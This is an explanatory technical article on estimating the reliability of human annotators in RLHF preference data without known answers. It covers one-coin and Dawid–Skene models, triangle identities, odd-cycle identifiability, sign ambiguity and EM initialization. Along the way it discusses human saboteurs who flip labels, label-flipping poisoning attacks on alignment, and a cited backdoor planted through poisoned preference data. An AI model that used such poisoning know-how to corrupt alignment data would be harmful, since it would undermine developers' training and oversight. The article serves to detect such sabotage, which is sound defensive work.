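# How accurately individual annotators' reliability can be estimated from sparsely labelled preference data

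## How can an annotator's reliability be estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

Developers train language models partly on human preferences. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses, together called a comparison, and picks the better response. That pick is a label, and a preference dataset contains many thousands of labels. Developers usually train on such a dataset through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, annotators rank outputs. Second, where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority. Third, the developer fits a reward model, which can score any output. Fourth, the developer fine-tunes the language model towards outputs that score high.

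The reward model usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in their survey of the statistics of RLHF. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability

σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward model is trained to give scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model to the labels directly. Neither formula includes who gave each label. As Liu and colleagues point out, this treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism. A reversed label therefore pushes training in the opposite direction, and nothing in the standard procedure gives it less weight.

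Most wrong labels are honest mistakes, made because people are tired or the question is hard. But a contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that they had sometimes chosen at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst output, in order to sabotage the training. This is one anonymous person's account, and the contractor doubted that it made much difference, with hundreds of others also rating. Security researchers worry about similar behaviour. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, regard a malicious annotator who can change only the labels as arguably the most realistic attacker on preference data.

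The harm that one such person could do is uncertain. In a hypothetical project, 200 annotators each label 50 comparisons (L = 50), which the organisation assigns at random, and each of the 5,000 comparisons receives two labels (r = 2). One annotator therefore supplies 50 of the 10,000 labels, or 0.5%. According to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) could plant a harmful backdoor in a language model with the same share of poisoned preference data. The equal percentages prove little, since that attack inserted poisoned data and the annotator here has to label whatever the project assigns. By contrast, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues (2025) that an attacker who injects data into a fixed preference dataset may need a large poisoned set. An organisation would still want to know how reliable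 each annotator is, because it has to decide whose labels to keep and whom to go on paying.

The obvious way to check an annotator is to mix in gold comparisons, whose right answers the organisation already knows, and count the errors. A staff member must first decide each of those answers, and open-ended prompts often have no right answer. Without gold comparisons, the organisation can only compare an annotator with other annotators.

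### One coin per annotator

The idea that reliability can be estimated without knowing the right answers comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often individual observers make mistakes in compiling patient records when the patient's true response is not available. They could have scored each observer if they had known the true responses, or worked out the most likely true responses, by trusting the better observers more, if they had known the error rates. Since they had neither, they treated both as unknowns and looked for the error rates that make the recorded answers most probable. They computed these with expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between inferring the true responses and re-estimating the error rates.

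In their model, each observer has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that observer is to give each answer for each true answer. The documentation of Stan, a statistical modelling language, describes extending the model to raters who each see only some of the items as relatively straightforward. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to preference data, with a three-by-three matrix for "first response", "tie" and "second response".

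With no ties the matrix is two by two, and the simplest version needs only one number from it. This is the one-coin model, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, define as the special case where an annotator is equally likely to be right whatever the true answer is. It makes three assumptions:

- Each comparison has a latent truth, a right answer that nobody observes.
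- Each annotator's label matches the latent truth with a fixed probability p, the annotator's accuracy, which is the same for every comparison.
- Given the latent truth, annotators err independently of one another.

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, write the model in terms of reliability, θ = 2p − 1, which makes the algebra easier. An annotator who is always right has θ = 1, one who guesses at random has θ = 0, and one who is wrong more often than right has a negative θ. Cox's contractor had θ = 0 when choosing at random and presumably a negative θ when picking the worst output.

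Suppose every honest annotator in the project has p = 0.75, so θ = 0.5. An inverting annotator judges as well as an honest one but reports the opposite on some or all comparisons. An annotator who inverts every comparison has p = 0.25 and θ = −0.5. The value is not −1 because this annotator misjudges which response is better a quarter of the time, and inverting those misjudgments produces correct labels.

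### What agreement reveals

Let annotators i and j label the same comparison. They agree if both are right or if both are wrong. Because they err independently, the probability of agreement is

pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ).

Now put (1 + θ)/2 in place of each p:

[(1 + θᵢ)(1 + θⱼ) + (1 − θᵢ)(1 − θⱼ)] / 4 = (1 + θᵢθⱼ) / 2.

The terms with a single θ cancel and only the product survives. Nearly everything that one can learn about annotators without gold comparisons goes back to this identity. The rate of agreement is something an organisation can count, while the reliabilities are what it wants to know, and the latent truth has dropped out of the equation. (Bonald and Combes have the same fact in another form: code the two possible labels as +1 and −1, and the expected product of two annotators' labels on a shared comparison is θᵢθⱼ.)

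Two honest annotators have θᵢθⱼ = 0.25, so they agree with probability 0.625. This is the sum of the probability that both are right (0.5625) and the probability that both are wrong (0.0625). For an honest annotator and one who always inverts, the product is −0.25 and the probability of agreement is 0.375. An annotator who clicks at random agrees with any other annotator with probability 0.5.

If annotator j's reliability θⱼ were known, annotator i's could be calculated from the rate a at which the two agree, as θᵢ = (2a − 1)/θⱼ. For example, if they agree at a rate of 0.375 and θⱼ is 0.5, then θᵢ is −0.5. Usually θⱼ is unknown too, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. The signs are also ambiguous, because two inverting annotators with reliability −0.5 agree at a rate of 0.625, the same rate as two annotators with reliability 0.5. Whether further annotators supply enough equations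 depends on whether the reliabilities are identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the labels determines them uniquely, so unlimited data would reveal them.

The identity assumes that each annotator is equally accurate on every comparison, which is a strong assumption. Two annotators who are always right on the easy half of the comparisons and toss a coin on the hard half each have an overall accuracy of 0.75. They agree on all the easy comparisons and half of the hard ones, so their agreement rate is 0.75, whereas the identity predicts 0.625. Solving for θ on the assumption that they are equally good gives 0.71, or an accuracy of about 0.85, which is too high for both. Liu and colleagues describe models that allow for varying accuracy by giving each annotator a parameter β that multiplies the score difference inside σ, so an annotator with a positive β is right more often when the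 difference is larger. The drawback is that these models must also estimate the score differences.

The independence assumption can fail too. Cox's article is mainly about contractors who break the rules by having an AI system do their work, which one of them says happens all the time. Two annotators who paste their comparisons into the same chatbot will share its errors, so they will agree even when they are wrong, and the identity would overestimate both annotators' accuracy.

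### The answer, the accuracy and the verdict

People fit these models to infer the right answer to each comparison, to estimate each annotator's accuracy, or to decide whether a particular annotator is malicious. It is easy to mistake a good result on one of these tasks for a good result on the others.

A single annotator who inverts every answer barely changes the overall accuracy of the labels. If all 200 annotators are honest, 75% of the labels in the project are right, and if one of them inverts every answer, 74.75% are. A procedure for cleaning the labels could therefore do very well on any overall measure without detecting that annotator.

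A model of annotator reliability can improve training even when its estimates for individual annotators are poor, as work by Huang and colleagues shows. They inferred latent preferences with a Dawid–Skene model, gave less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed, and trained language models on the result. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, this raised a DPO-trained model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%, and most of the benefit disappeared when they left out the inference step. But the Dawid–Skene model also gave some annotators extremely low reliability scores, and these were mainly people who had labelled very few comparisons, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss them based on their scores. Their other dataset, HelpSteer2, has no annotator identities, so they used each annotation's position in the record as a stand-in for a person.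 Training improved there too, although the model could not have been estimating any individual's reliability.

Theorists also treat estimating reliability and inferring answers as separate problems. Bonald and Combes bound the minimax error in estimating reliability, which is the worst-case error of the best possible estimator, and note that their bound cannot easily be compared with an earlier one for errors in the inferred answers. Knowing the annotators' reliabilities does help to infer the answers, because the best rule is then a weighted vote in which an annotator with reliability θ has weight ln((1 + θ)/(1 − θ)). This weight is 1.10 for an honest annotator in the project and −1.10 for the inverting one. A saboteur is hard to identify, but once the organisation has identified one, that person's labels are as informative as anybody else's, provided the inverting continues.

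Accuracy alone cannot establish that an annotator is malicious. Even if an organisation knew for certain that somebody's accuracy was 0.25, that person might have misread the instructions or confused the two buttons. A saboteur who could judge with an accuracy of 0.75 but inverts one comparison in ten has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, and many honest people will be no more accurate than that.

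It is also unclear what an annotator is supposed to be accurate about. Huang and colleagues say that their latent preference is a statistical device for combining conflicting labels, not an objectively correct answer. Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is a sensible check when they stand in for the designers' own judgement or give evidence about a matter of fact, but not when they represent a population with differing views. In that last case, a low θ may just mean dissent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many of the responses express a preference at all. When they filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The latent truth in preference data is therefore best read as whatever the reliable annotators in the pool converge on, and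 it can change when the pool changes. The one-coin model is most defensible for comparisons where one response is plainly wrong or dangerous, which are also the comparisons where sabotage would worry an organisation most.

### How little two annotators share

All of this requires the organisation to measure how often two annotators agree, which it mostly can't do in the project of 200. Each of an annotator's 50 comparisons has one other label, a peer label, from one of the 199 other annotators. The overlap between two given annotators, the number of comparisons that both have labelled, is therefore 50/199 on average, or about 0.25. About 78% of pairs share no comparisons, and fewer than 3% share two or more. Two annotators who share a single comparison either agreed on it or didn't, so their observed agreement rate can only be 0 or 1, not 0.625 or 0.375. Real datasets vary considerably in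 how much their annotators overlap, but two labels per comparison is not unusually few.

The organisation does have some sparse overlap between annotators. The interaction graph represents this overlap, with a node for each annotator and an edge between any two who both labelled at least one of the same comparisons. In this project each annotator has edges to about 44 others, nearly all of them based on a single comparison. One edge is of little use alone, but pooling them provides more information. If the peers are honest, an honest annotator should match about 31 of the 50 peer labels, and one who always inverts their labels should match about 19.

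## When do the labels determine an annotator's reliability at all?

Whether the labels can determine an annotator's reliability depends less on how many labels there are than on which annotators label the same comparisons. If two different sets of reliabilities would produce the same labels equally often, no method can tell them apart from the labels, however many the organisation collects. If a method still gives a single answer on a smaller dataset, that answer comes from its assumptions.

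### One label per comparison

Suppose that each comparison gets one label and that the organisation shows the two responses in random order. The first response is then the better one half of the time. An annotator with accuracy p picks the first response either by being right when it is better or by being wrong when it is worse, so

P(picks the first response) = ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

P(any particular sequence of 50 picks) = (½)⁵⁰.

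The likelihood, the probability of the recorded labels under each candidate value of the annotator's accuracy θ, is the same for every θ. An honest annotator, one who clicks at random and one who inverts every answer all produce labels that look like fair coin tosses, so more labels of the same kind would not distinguish them. *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2018) likewise notes that nobody can estimate workers' skills if each task has only one worker.

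The labels do carry some information about an annotator's reliability if one answer is more often correct than the other. Suppose each comparison is between a response from a new model and one from an old model, and the organisation records which is which. Let m, the class imbalance, be the share of comparisons in which the new model's response is better minus the share in which the old model's is. An annotator then picks the new model's response with probability (1 + mθ)/2. If the new model is better in 70% of comparisons, m is 0.4, so an honest annotator with θ = 0.5 picks the new model's response 60% of the time and an inverting one with θ = −0.5 picks it 40% of the time.

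Counting these picks gives the organisation only the product mθ. A rate of 60% also fits m = 0.25 with θ = 0.8, or m = −0.4 with θ = −0.5, where the old model is better and the annotator usually picks the worse response. If the organisation knew m from another source, it could solve for θ, which is one of several ways to add information to single labels.

### Two labels and three annotators

A second label on each comparison allows the organisation to count agreements. It helps to rescale the agreement rate a between annotators i and j so that it runs from −1 (they never agree) to 1 (they always do):

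Cᵢⱼ = 2aᵢⱼ − 1 = θᵢθⱼ.

With the responses in random order, each of the two ways to agree has probability (1 + Cᵢⱼ)/4 and each of the two ways to disagree has probability (1 − Cᵢⱼ)/4. The reliabilities therefore affect the likelihood only through the products Cᵢⱼ. Two annotators give one equation with two unknowns, and adding annotators who guess at random doesn't help. In an example from Bonald and Combes, everyone except annotators 1 and 2 has θ = 0. The data then determine nothing about those two except θ₁θ₂, however many labels the others supply.

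A third annotator who isn't guessing changes this. Multiply the two products that involve annotator k:

CᵢₖCⱼₖ = θᵢθₖ · θⱼθₖ = θₖ²Cᵢⱼ, and therefore θₖ² = CᵢₖCⱼₖ / Cᵢⱼ.

This is the triangle identity. For example, suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 70% of the comparisons they share, annotators 1 and 3 on 30%, and annotators 2 and 3 on 37.5%. Then C₁₂ = 0.4, C₁₃ = −0.4 and C₂₃ = −0.25, which gives

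- θ₁² = 0.4 × (−0.4) / (−0.25) = 0.64,
- θ₂² = 0.4 × (−0.25) / (−0.4) = 0.25,
- θ₃² = (−0.4) × (−0.25) / 0.4 = 0.25.

The reliabilities have absolute values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and finding them didn't require knowing any correct answers. The negative products also show that annotator 3's reliability has the opposite sign to the other two. The three annotators need not all have labelled the same comparison, since each pair can share a different set of comparisons. In a project with two labels per comparison, the pairs' sets never overlap.

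The identity fails if Cᵢⱼ is zero, which happens when annotator i or j is guessing. Bonald and Combes therefore require at least three annotators with a nonzero θ.

### Why the graph needs an odd cycle

Bonald and Combes assume that every annotator is equally likely to label any given item, so with enough data every pair of annotators will have labelled some of the same items. In many real projects, some pairs never label the same item because they speak different languages or work for different contractors. *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2019) shows which patterns of shared items are enough to determine each annotator's reliability.

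The reliabilities are identifiable, apart from a question of sign, if and only if every connected component of the interaction graph contains an odd cycle. The graph here includes only edges between annotators who share an unlimited number of comparisons. A connected component is a set of annotators linked to one another, directly or through others, and to nobody outside the set. An odd cycle is a closed loop with an odd number of edges, the shortest being a triangle. A component without one is called bipartite, because its annotators can be divided into two groups so that every edge runs from one group to the other.

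A path of three annotators shows what goes wrong without one. Annotator 2 shares comparisons with annotators 1 and 3, who share none with each other. The data determine θ₁θ₂ and θ₂θ₃, and both of these possibilities fit:

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₁θ₂ | θ₂θ₃ | θ₁θ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equally good annotators | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A weak one between two strong ones | 0.8 | 0.3125 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

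The second row comes from the first by multiplying θ₁ and θ₃ by 1.6 and dividing θ₂ by 1.6. In any bipartite component, multiplying every θ in one group by a constant and dividing every θ in the other group by it leaves all observed products unchanged. If annotators 1 and 3 start sharing comparisons, the path becomes a triangle and this rescaling changes an observed product, since θ₁θ₃ is 0.25 in the first row and 0.64 in the second.

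Four annotators in a ring supply four equations for four unknowns, yet their reliabilities are not identifiable, so the triangle does not work simply because it has three equations for three unknowns. It works because it has an odd number of annotators. We can write θ₁ = C₁₂/θ₂, then replace θ₂ with C₂₃/θ₃, and continue around the ring until we return to annotator 1. The remaining unknown alternates between the denominator and the numerator with each step. After an odd number of steps, we get θ₁ = (something known)/θ₁, which we can solve for θ₁². After an even number, we get θ₁ = (something known) × θ₁, where the known factor is 1, so the equation holds for any θ₁.

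One odd cycle is enough for a whole component, because the organisation can follow the edges outwards from it, dividing each edge's product by the reliability it has just found to get the next annotator's. For 200 annotators, 200 suitably placed edges would be enough.

How an organisation assigns work can therefore matter more than how many labels it collects. Suppose the project of 200 kept its 10,000 labels but put the annotators in 100 fixed couples, with both members of a couple labelling the same 50 comparisons. Each couple's agreement rate would be estimated from 50 shared comparisons, far more than random assignment provides. But each couple would be a component with a single edge, which is bipartite. If a couple agreed on 37.5% of its comparisons, the organisation would know that one of the two was wrong more often than right, but could never tell which from the labels.

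A less obvious case is a quality-control scheme in which every comparison gets one label from a contractor and one from an in-house reviewer. Every edge runs between a contractor and a reviewer, so even unlimited data can't show whether the contractors have an accuracy of 0.90 and the reviewers 0.66, or the reverse. If the graph is connected, the data can still reveal a contractor who inverts labels. Multiplying the contractors' reliabilities by a positive constant and dividing the reviewers' by the same constant preserves every sign and the ratio between any two contractors' reliabilities, so the inverting contractor has the opposite sign to the other contractors in every solution that fits.

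The short statement of the theorem omits the condition that the annotators in the odd cycle aren't guessing at random. In Bonald and Combes's example, only two annotators aren't guessing, and the reliabilities aren't identifiable even if the graph has many triangles. The proof by Ma and colleagues assumes that the products it divides by along the odd cycle are nonzero, and they suggest discarding annotators whose reliability is close to zero. In practice, an annotator who clicks at random doesn't link other annotators, and one should remove such people from the graph before looking for odd cycles. The theorem also assumes that the organisation has no outside knowledge of the reliabilities. Knowing one annotator's nonzero θ from gold comparisons would fix the constant for the whole component, bipartite or not.

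### Which side is honest?

The triangle identity gives θ², so it does not determine the sign of θ. No other identity based on the labels can determine it either, because replacing every θ with −θ and every latent truth with its opposite leaves the probability of each possible set of labels unchanged. Ma and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which all annotators but one always agree with each other and always disagree with the last. These labels are consistent with the last annotator always being wrong and with all the others always being wrong.

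The usual way out is to assume that the reliabilities sum to more than zero. Bonald and Combes turn this into a formula for when everyone shares comparisons with everyone else:

θₖ · (θ₁ + … + θₙ) = θₖ² + (the sum of Cᵢₖ over all other annotators i).

If the sum in brackets is positive, θₖ has the same sign as the right-hand side. For annotator 3 in the example above, the right-hand side is 0.25 − 0.4 − 0.25 = −0.4, so θ₃ is −0.5. For sparser graphs, Ma and colleagues give an arbitrary annotator a positive sign and work outward along the edges, giving two connected annotators opposite signs when their product is negative. If the reliabilities then add up to a negative total, they flip every sign.

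This assumption can fail even when most annotators are honest. Three honest annotators with θ = 0.5 each have a total of 1.5, while two expert saboteurs who invert every answer and have θ = −0.9 each have a total of −1.8. The saboteurs outweigh the honest annotators because they know the right answers better.

In the project of 200, the assumption looks safe. One inverting annotator among 199 honest ones leaves a total of 99, and about half the annotators would have to invert their labels to make the total negative. But this holds only if the graph is connected. Each component has its own sign ambiguity, so a graph with ten components has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs that fit the labels equally well. The organisation therefore has to make the assumption separately for each component.

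Suppose five of the annotators handle all the Polish prompts and label nothing else, and three of the five invert every answer. Their reliabilities sum to −0.5, so the rule flips the signs, giving the two honest annotators θ = −0.5 and the three saboteurs θ = 0.5. The organisation would then dismiss the wrong people and, if it weighted votes by these estimates, would also reverse the inferred answers. More Polish labels would only make the organisation more confident in the wrong estimates. This would happen even if the other 195 annotators were all honest, because none of them has labelled a comparison that any of the five also labelled.

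Ma and colleagues ran a simulation in which workers with negative skills predominated. Their method recovered nearly everything about the skills except the sign, so it got about 97% of the answers wrong, whereas somebody who knew the skills would have got about 3% wrong.

The sign is only one bit of information per component, and it is easy to supply. Any knowledge that rules out the flipped solution is enough, for example confidence that one particular Polish speaker on the staff is right more often than wrong. Alternatively, a bilingual annotator who isn't guessing and shares enough comparisons with both groups would join the components.

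The analysis above treats a saboteur as a one-coin annotator with a negative θ. Someone deliberately trying to defeat the estimation may behave differently, and their agreement rates with other annotators may then not be products of reliabilities. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) treats such rates as corrupted entries in a table that would otherwise consist of these products, and allows the corruption to be arbitrarily large.

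### Annotators who err more on one answer than the other

The one-coin model also assumes that an annotator is equally accurate whichever response is better. But an annotator who likes long responses will usually be right when the longer response is better and often wrong when the shorter one is. The general Dawid–Skene model allows for this by giving each annotator two parameters when there are two possible answers: the probability b of picking the longer response when it is better, and the probability a of picking it when it is worse. The share of comparisons in which the longer response is better is also unknown, so K annotators give 2K + 1 unknowns, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) sets out.

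With three annotators, there are seven unknowns. The organisation can count how often each annotator picks the longer response and how often each pair agrees, but that gives only six numbers. If all three label the same comparisons, it can also count how often all three pick the longer response, which gives the seventh.

With more annotators the counting becomes deceptive. Four annotators have nine unknowns, while singles and pairs give ten numbers. But the ten numbers aren't independent. Code the two picks as +1 and −1, let m be the class imbalance again (now between longer and shorter), and let θ = b − a, which reduces to 2p − 1 in the one-coin model. The covariance between two annotators' labels is then

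(1 − m²) θᵢθⱼ.

Each annotator has one quantity θ√(1 − m²), and the covariance between two annotators is the product of their quantities. The pairs therefore supply only K independent numbers. The singles supply another K, so together they give 2K numbers for 2K + 1 unknowns, which is one too few however many annotators there are.

Here are two situations that no amount of pairwise data could separate. In each of them all the annotators are alike:

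| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 50% | 80% |
| Annotator is right when the longer one is better | 75% | 62.5% |
| Annotator is right when the shorter one is better | 75% | 100% |
| Annotator picks the longer one | 50% | 50% |
| Two annotators agree | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Three annotators all pick the longer one | 21.9% | 19.5% |
| Three annotators all pick the shorter one | 21.9% | 24.2% |

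The situations differ only in how often three annotators agree on a particular answer. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) bases a method on this difference. For three labels on the same comparison, the average product of their deviations from their means is −2m(1 − m²)θᵢθⱼθₖ. This is a product of the same per-annotator quantities and a factor that depends only on m. Dividing by the quantities already determined from the pairs leaves that factor, which gives m, and the other unknowns can then be calculated.

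Other papers reach the same conclusion through Kruskal's theorem on when a three-way table of probabilities has a unique decomposition. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) applies it to binary labels and finds that three labels suffice if they are independent given the truth and none of them is a pure guess. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces an earlier proof that two labels are not enough. *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (Jain and Oh, 2013) recovers the confusion matrices from pairs and triples of labels for any number of possible answers, provided that every answer is sometimes the true one and that the answers are sufficiently distinguishable. This would cover preference data with ties. As with the sign of θ, the data cannot determine which latent answer is which.

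With preference data, an organisation that randomises the order of the responses and codes the labels as "first" and "second", rather than "longer" and "shorter", knows that m is zero. This removes the extra unknown. An annotator's bias towards the first response is then how far their rate of picking it exceeds 50%, and the covariances give θ as in the one-coin model. Two labels per comparison are therefore enough to identify a bias towards a position on the screen but not, in general, a bias towards length.

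The ambiguity also matters less than it may seem if the goal is only to find saboteurs. The annotators' overall accuracy is 75% in Situation A and 70% in Situation B. Once the sign is settled, pairwise data can show whether the annotators are mostly right, but not which kind of mistake they make.

Most preference projects don't have three labels on every comparison, so a method that needs only two labels per comparison would be useful, even when m is unknown. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, found extra conditions under which this is possible. For example, one annotator might never pick the longer response unless it is better. Each comparison where this annotator picks the longer response is then in effect a gold comparison. The organisation can use a colleague's picks on those comparisons to work out how accurate the colleague is when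 the longer response is better. If there is also an annotator who never wrongly picks the shorter response, the organisation can complete the colleague's confusion matrix in the same way. It doesn't have to know in advance who these annotators are, and an approximate version of the result holds if they make such mistakes only rarely.

Ibrahim and colleagues prove a second theorem, with weaker requirements, for cases without such reliable specialists. No annotator may be a pure guesser. There must be two separate groups of annotators such that every member of one shares comparisons with every member of the other, and everyone outside the groups must share comparisons with someone inside them. The confusion matrices within each group must also be "sufficiently scattered", which roughly means that the annotators' strengths differ enough.

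This last condition is considerably easier to meet than having infallible specialists, but only when there are three or more possible answers. "Sufficiently scattered" means, in part, that the confusion matrices must cover a certain cone, and for two answers that cone is the entire range of nonnegative values. Covering it requires each group to have someone who never wrongly picks the longer response and someone who never wrongly picks the shorter one. So for plain preference labels without ties, the second theorem's condition is hardly weaker than the first's, and few pools of human annotators will satisfy it exactly.

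### The project of 200

In the project of 200 annotators, two labels per comparison and random assignment give about 4,400 edges and about 14,000 triangles, and a typical annotator belongs to roughly 200 of the triangles. The graph is almost certainly connected, and the reliabilities sum to far more than zero. So if the one-coin model is right, every annotator's reliability is identifiable, including the saboteur's.

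But each edge is estimated from only about 1.1 shared comparisons. In a triangle where each pair shares exactly one, every observed C is either 1 or −1, so the triangle identity also estimates θ² as either 1 or −1, when the true value is 0.25. For three honest annotators, the estimate is −1, which is impossible for a square, about 49% of the time. The probability is the same if one of the three is the inverting annotator, because the product of the three true Cs is θ₁²θ₂²θ₃² whatever the signs of the θs.

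Identifiability concerns what happens as the number of shared comparisons on each edge grows without limit. Hiring more people who each label 50 comparisons doesn't approach that limit. Doubling the workforce to 400 would raise the number of triangles only from about 14,000 to about 17,000, so a typical annotator would belong to fewer of them, and there would still be only 50 peer labels for judging each person.

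## How do spectral methods and EM compute the estimates?

In the project with 200 annotators, the organisation wants to estimate 200 accuracies from about 4,400 observed agreement rates, nearly all of them 0 or 1. The methods differ mainly in how many of these unreliable rates they combine into each estimate. Some combine so few that they can't work with two labels per comparison.

### One round of EM by hand

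EM starts with a guess at every annotator's accuracy and then repeats two steps. The E-step uses the current accuracies to calculate, for each comparison, the probability q that the first response is the better one:

q = A / (A + B).

Here A is the probability of the comparison's labels if the first response is better. It is the product of one factor per label, which is p for an annotator who picked the first response and 1 − p for one who picked the second. B is the probability of the same labels if the second response is better, so p and 1 − p swap. The formula assumes that the two responses are equally likely to be better before anyone labels the comparison.

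The M-step then sets each annotator's accuracy to the average probability that their labels are right. That probability is q where they picked the first response and 1 − q where they picked the second.

With two labels per comparison, the E-step needs only two formulas. If annotators i and j agree, the probability that both are right is

pᵢpⱼ / [pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)],

and if they disagree, the probability that i is the one who is right is

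pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) / [pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) + (1 − pᵢ)pⱼ].

Take the three annotators from the previous section, whose pairs agreed on 70%, 30% and 37.5% of shared comparisons, and suppose that each pair shares 40. A common way to start is to treat the majority vote as the truth. When two annotators agree, both count as right. When they disagree the vote is tied, so each counts as half right. Annotator 3 agreed with the others 27 times and disagreed 53 times, which gives a starting accuracy of (27 + 26.5)/80 = 0.669. The other two start at 0.750 and 0.769. The E-step then gives:

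| Pair | Agreements | Disagreements | Probability that both are right if they agree | Probability that the first-named is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 28 | 12 | 0.909 | 0.474 |
| 1 and 3 | 12 | 28 | 0.858 | 0.598 |
| 2 and 3 | 15 | 25 | 0.870 | 0.622 |

For annotator 3, the M-step averages over 80 labels:

(12 × 0.858 + 28 × 0.402 + 15 × 0.870 + 25 × 0.378) / 80 = 0.551.

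Further rounds work in the same way:

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.736 | 0.90 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.769 | 0.755 | 0.764 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.669 | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.25 |

The estimates converge to the values that the triangle identity gave. But after one round, annotator 3's estimated accuracy is slightly above 50%, although this annotator is wrong three times out of four.

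### Why the start matters

The majority vote causes the trouble in this example. With two labels per comparison, an annotator who agrees with peers at a rate a starts at an estimated accuracy of ½ + a/2, which can't be below 0.5. In the project of 200, an honest annotator would start at about 0.81 and one who inverts every answer at about 0.69. EM then has to move the second estimate below 0.5.

The majority vote is a much better starting point when each comparison has more labels. If 20 annotators with an accuracy of 0.75 label a comparison, their majority is right about 99% of the time, so treating it as the truth does little harm. With two such annotators, a majority vote that breaks ties at random is right 75% of the time, the same as a single annotator.

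A bad start can change EM's final estimates as well as add rounds. No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the likelihood can have several peaks, so different starts can lead to different stopping points. The simplest bad start gives every annotator an accuracy of ½. Every q is then ½, so every new accuracy is also ½ and the estimates never change.

EM can also settle on a wrong solution when annotators mostly share comparisons within their own group. Suppose the 200 annotators work in two offices, all of them are honest, and 45 of each annotator's 50 peer labels come from their own office. If EM starts with accuracies of 0.75 in one office and 0.25 in the other, these values fit the agreement within each office perfectly, because two inverting annotators agree as often as two honest ones. Each annotator's five peer labels from the other office are evidence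 against these values, but they are too few to correct the error. If all agreement rates equal their expected values, EM settles at accuracies of 0.72 and 0.28. This solution implies that annotators from different offices agree on 40% of their shared comparisons, when they really agree on 62.5%. To correct it, EM would have to move a whole office across 0.5, but any small change makes the recorded labels less probable.

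Starting from the majority vote would avoid this trap because it puts every annotator above 0.5, but a start that already reflects who agrees with whom would be better. Spectral initialization tries to provide one, and its simplest version uses only pairs of annotators.

### Starting from the best pair

Let Ĉᵢⱼ be the observed version of Cᵢⱼ, which means the number of agreements between i and j minus the number of disagreements, divided by Nᵢⱼ, the number of comparisons they share. For the one-coin model, Zhang and colleagues propose what they call Algorithm 2, which they state for the case where everybody labels everything:

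1. For each annotator k, find the two other annotators i and j with the largest |Ĉᵢⱼ|.
2. Put this pair into the triangle identity to get the size of θₖ.
3. Take the sign of θₖ from k's agreement with one fixed reference annotator.
4. If the average accuracy comes out below one half, replace every p with 1 − p.
5. Run EM from there for at least one round.

Bonald and Combes start in the same way but don't use EM. Their method, triangular estimation, also puts the pair with the largest |Ĉᵢⱼ|, which they call the most informative pair, into the triangle identity, and it takes the absolute value if the estimate of θₖ² is negative. To determine the sign of θₖ, they calculate the sum from the previous section, θₖ² plus all the Ĉᵢₖ, but they use its sign only for the annotator whose sum is furthest from zero. Every other annotator gets a sign based on whether they tend to agree or disagree with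 that annotator. The method needs no iteration and stores only running totals for each pair, not the labels, so an organisation could update the estimates as labels come in.

Choosing the pair with the largest |Ĉᵢⱼ| makes sense when pairs share many comparisons. The identity divides by Ĉᵢⱼ, so a value close to zero would magnify any error, and a large |Ĉᵢⱼ| suggests that neither i nor j is guessing. But if i and j share only one comparison, |Ĉᵢⱼ| is 1 however reliable they are. The rule would therefore choose two people who click at random and share one comparison over a pair that agrees on 35 of 40 shared comparisons, for which Ĉᵢⱼ is 0.75.

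In the project of 200, more than 4,000 pairs would tie for first place. If the choice among them ignores k, k shares comparisons with both members of the chosen pair only about 5% of the time. Bonald and Combes set Ĉ to zero for pairs who share no comparisons, so the other 95% of annotators would get an estimate of |θ| = 0. Nearly all the rest would get |θ| = 1. The true value is 0.5 for everybody, including the saboteur. Choosing only among pairs who share comparisons with k would give nearly everybody an estimate of 1.

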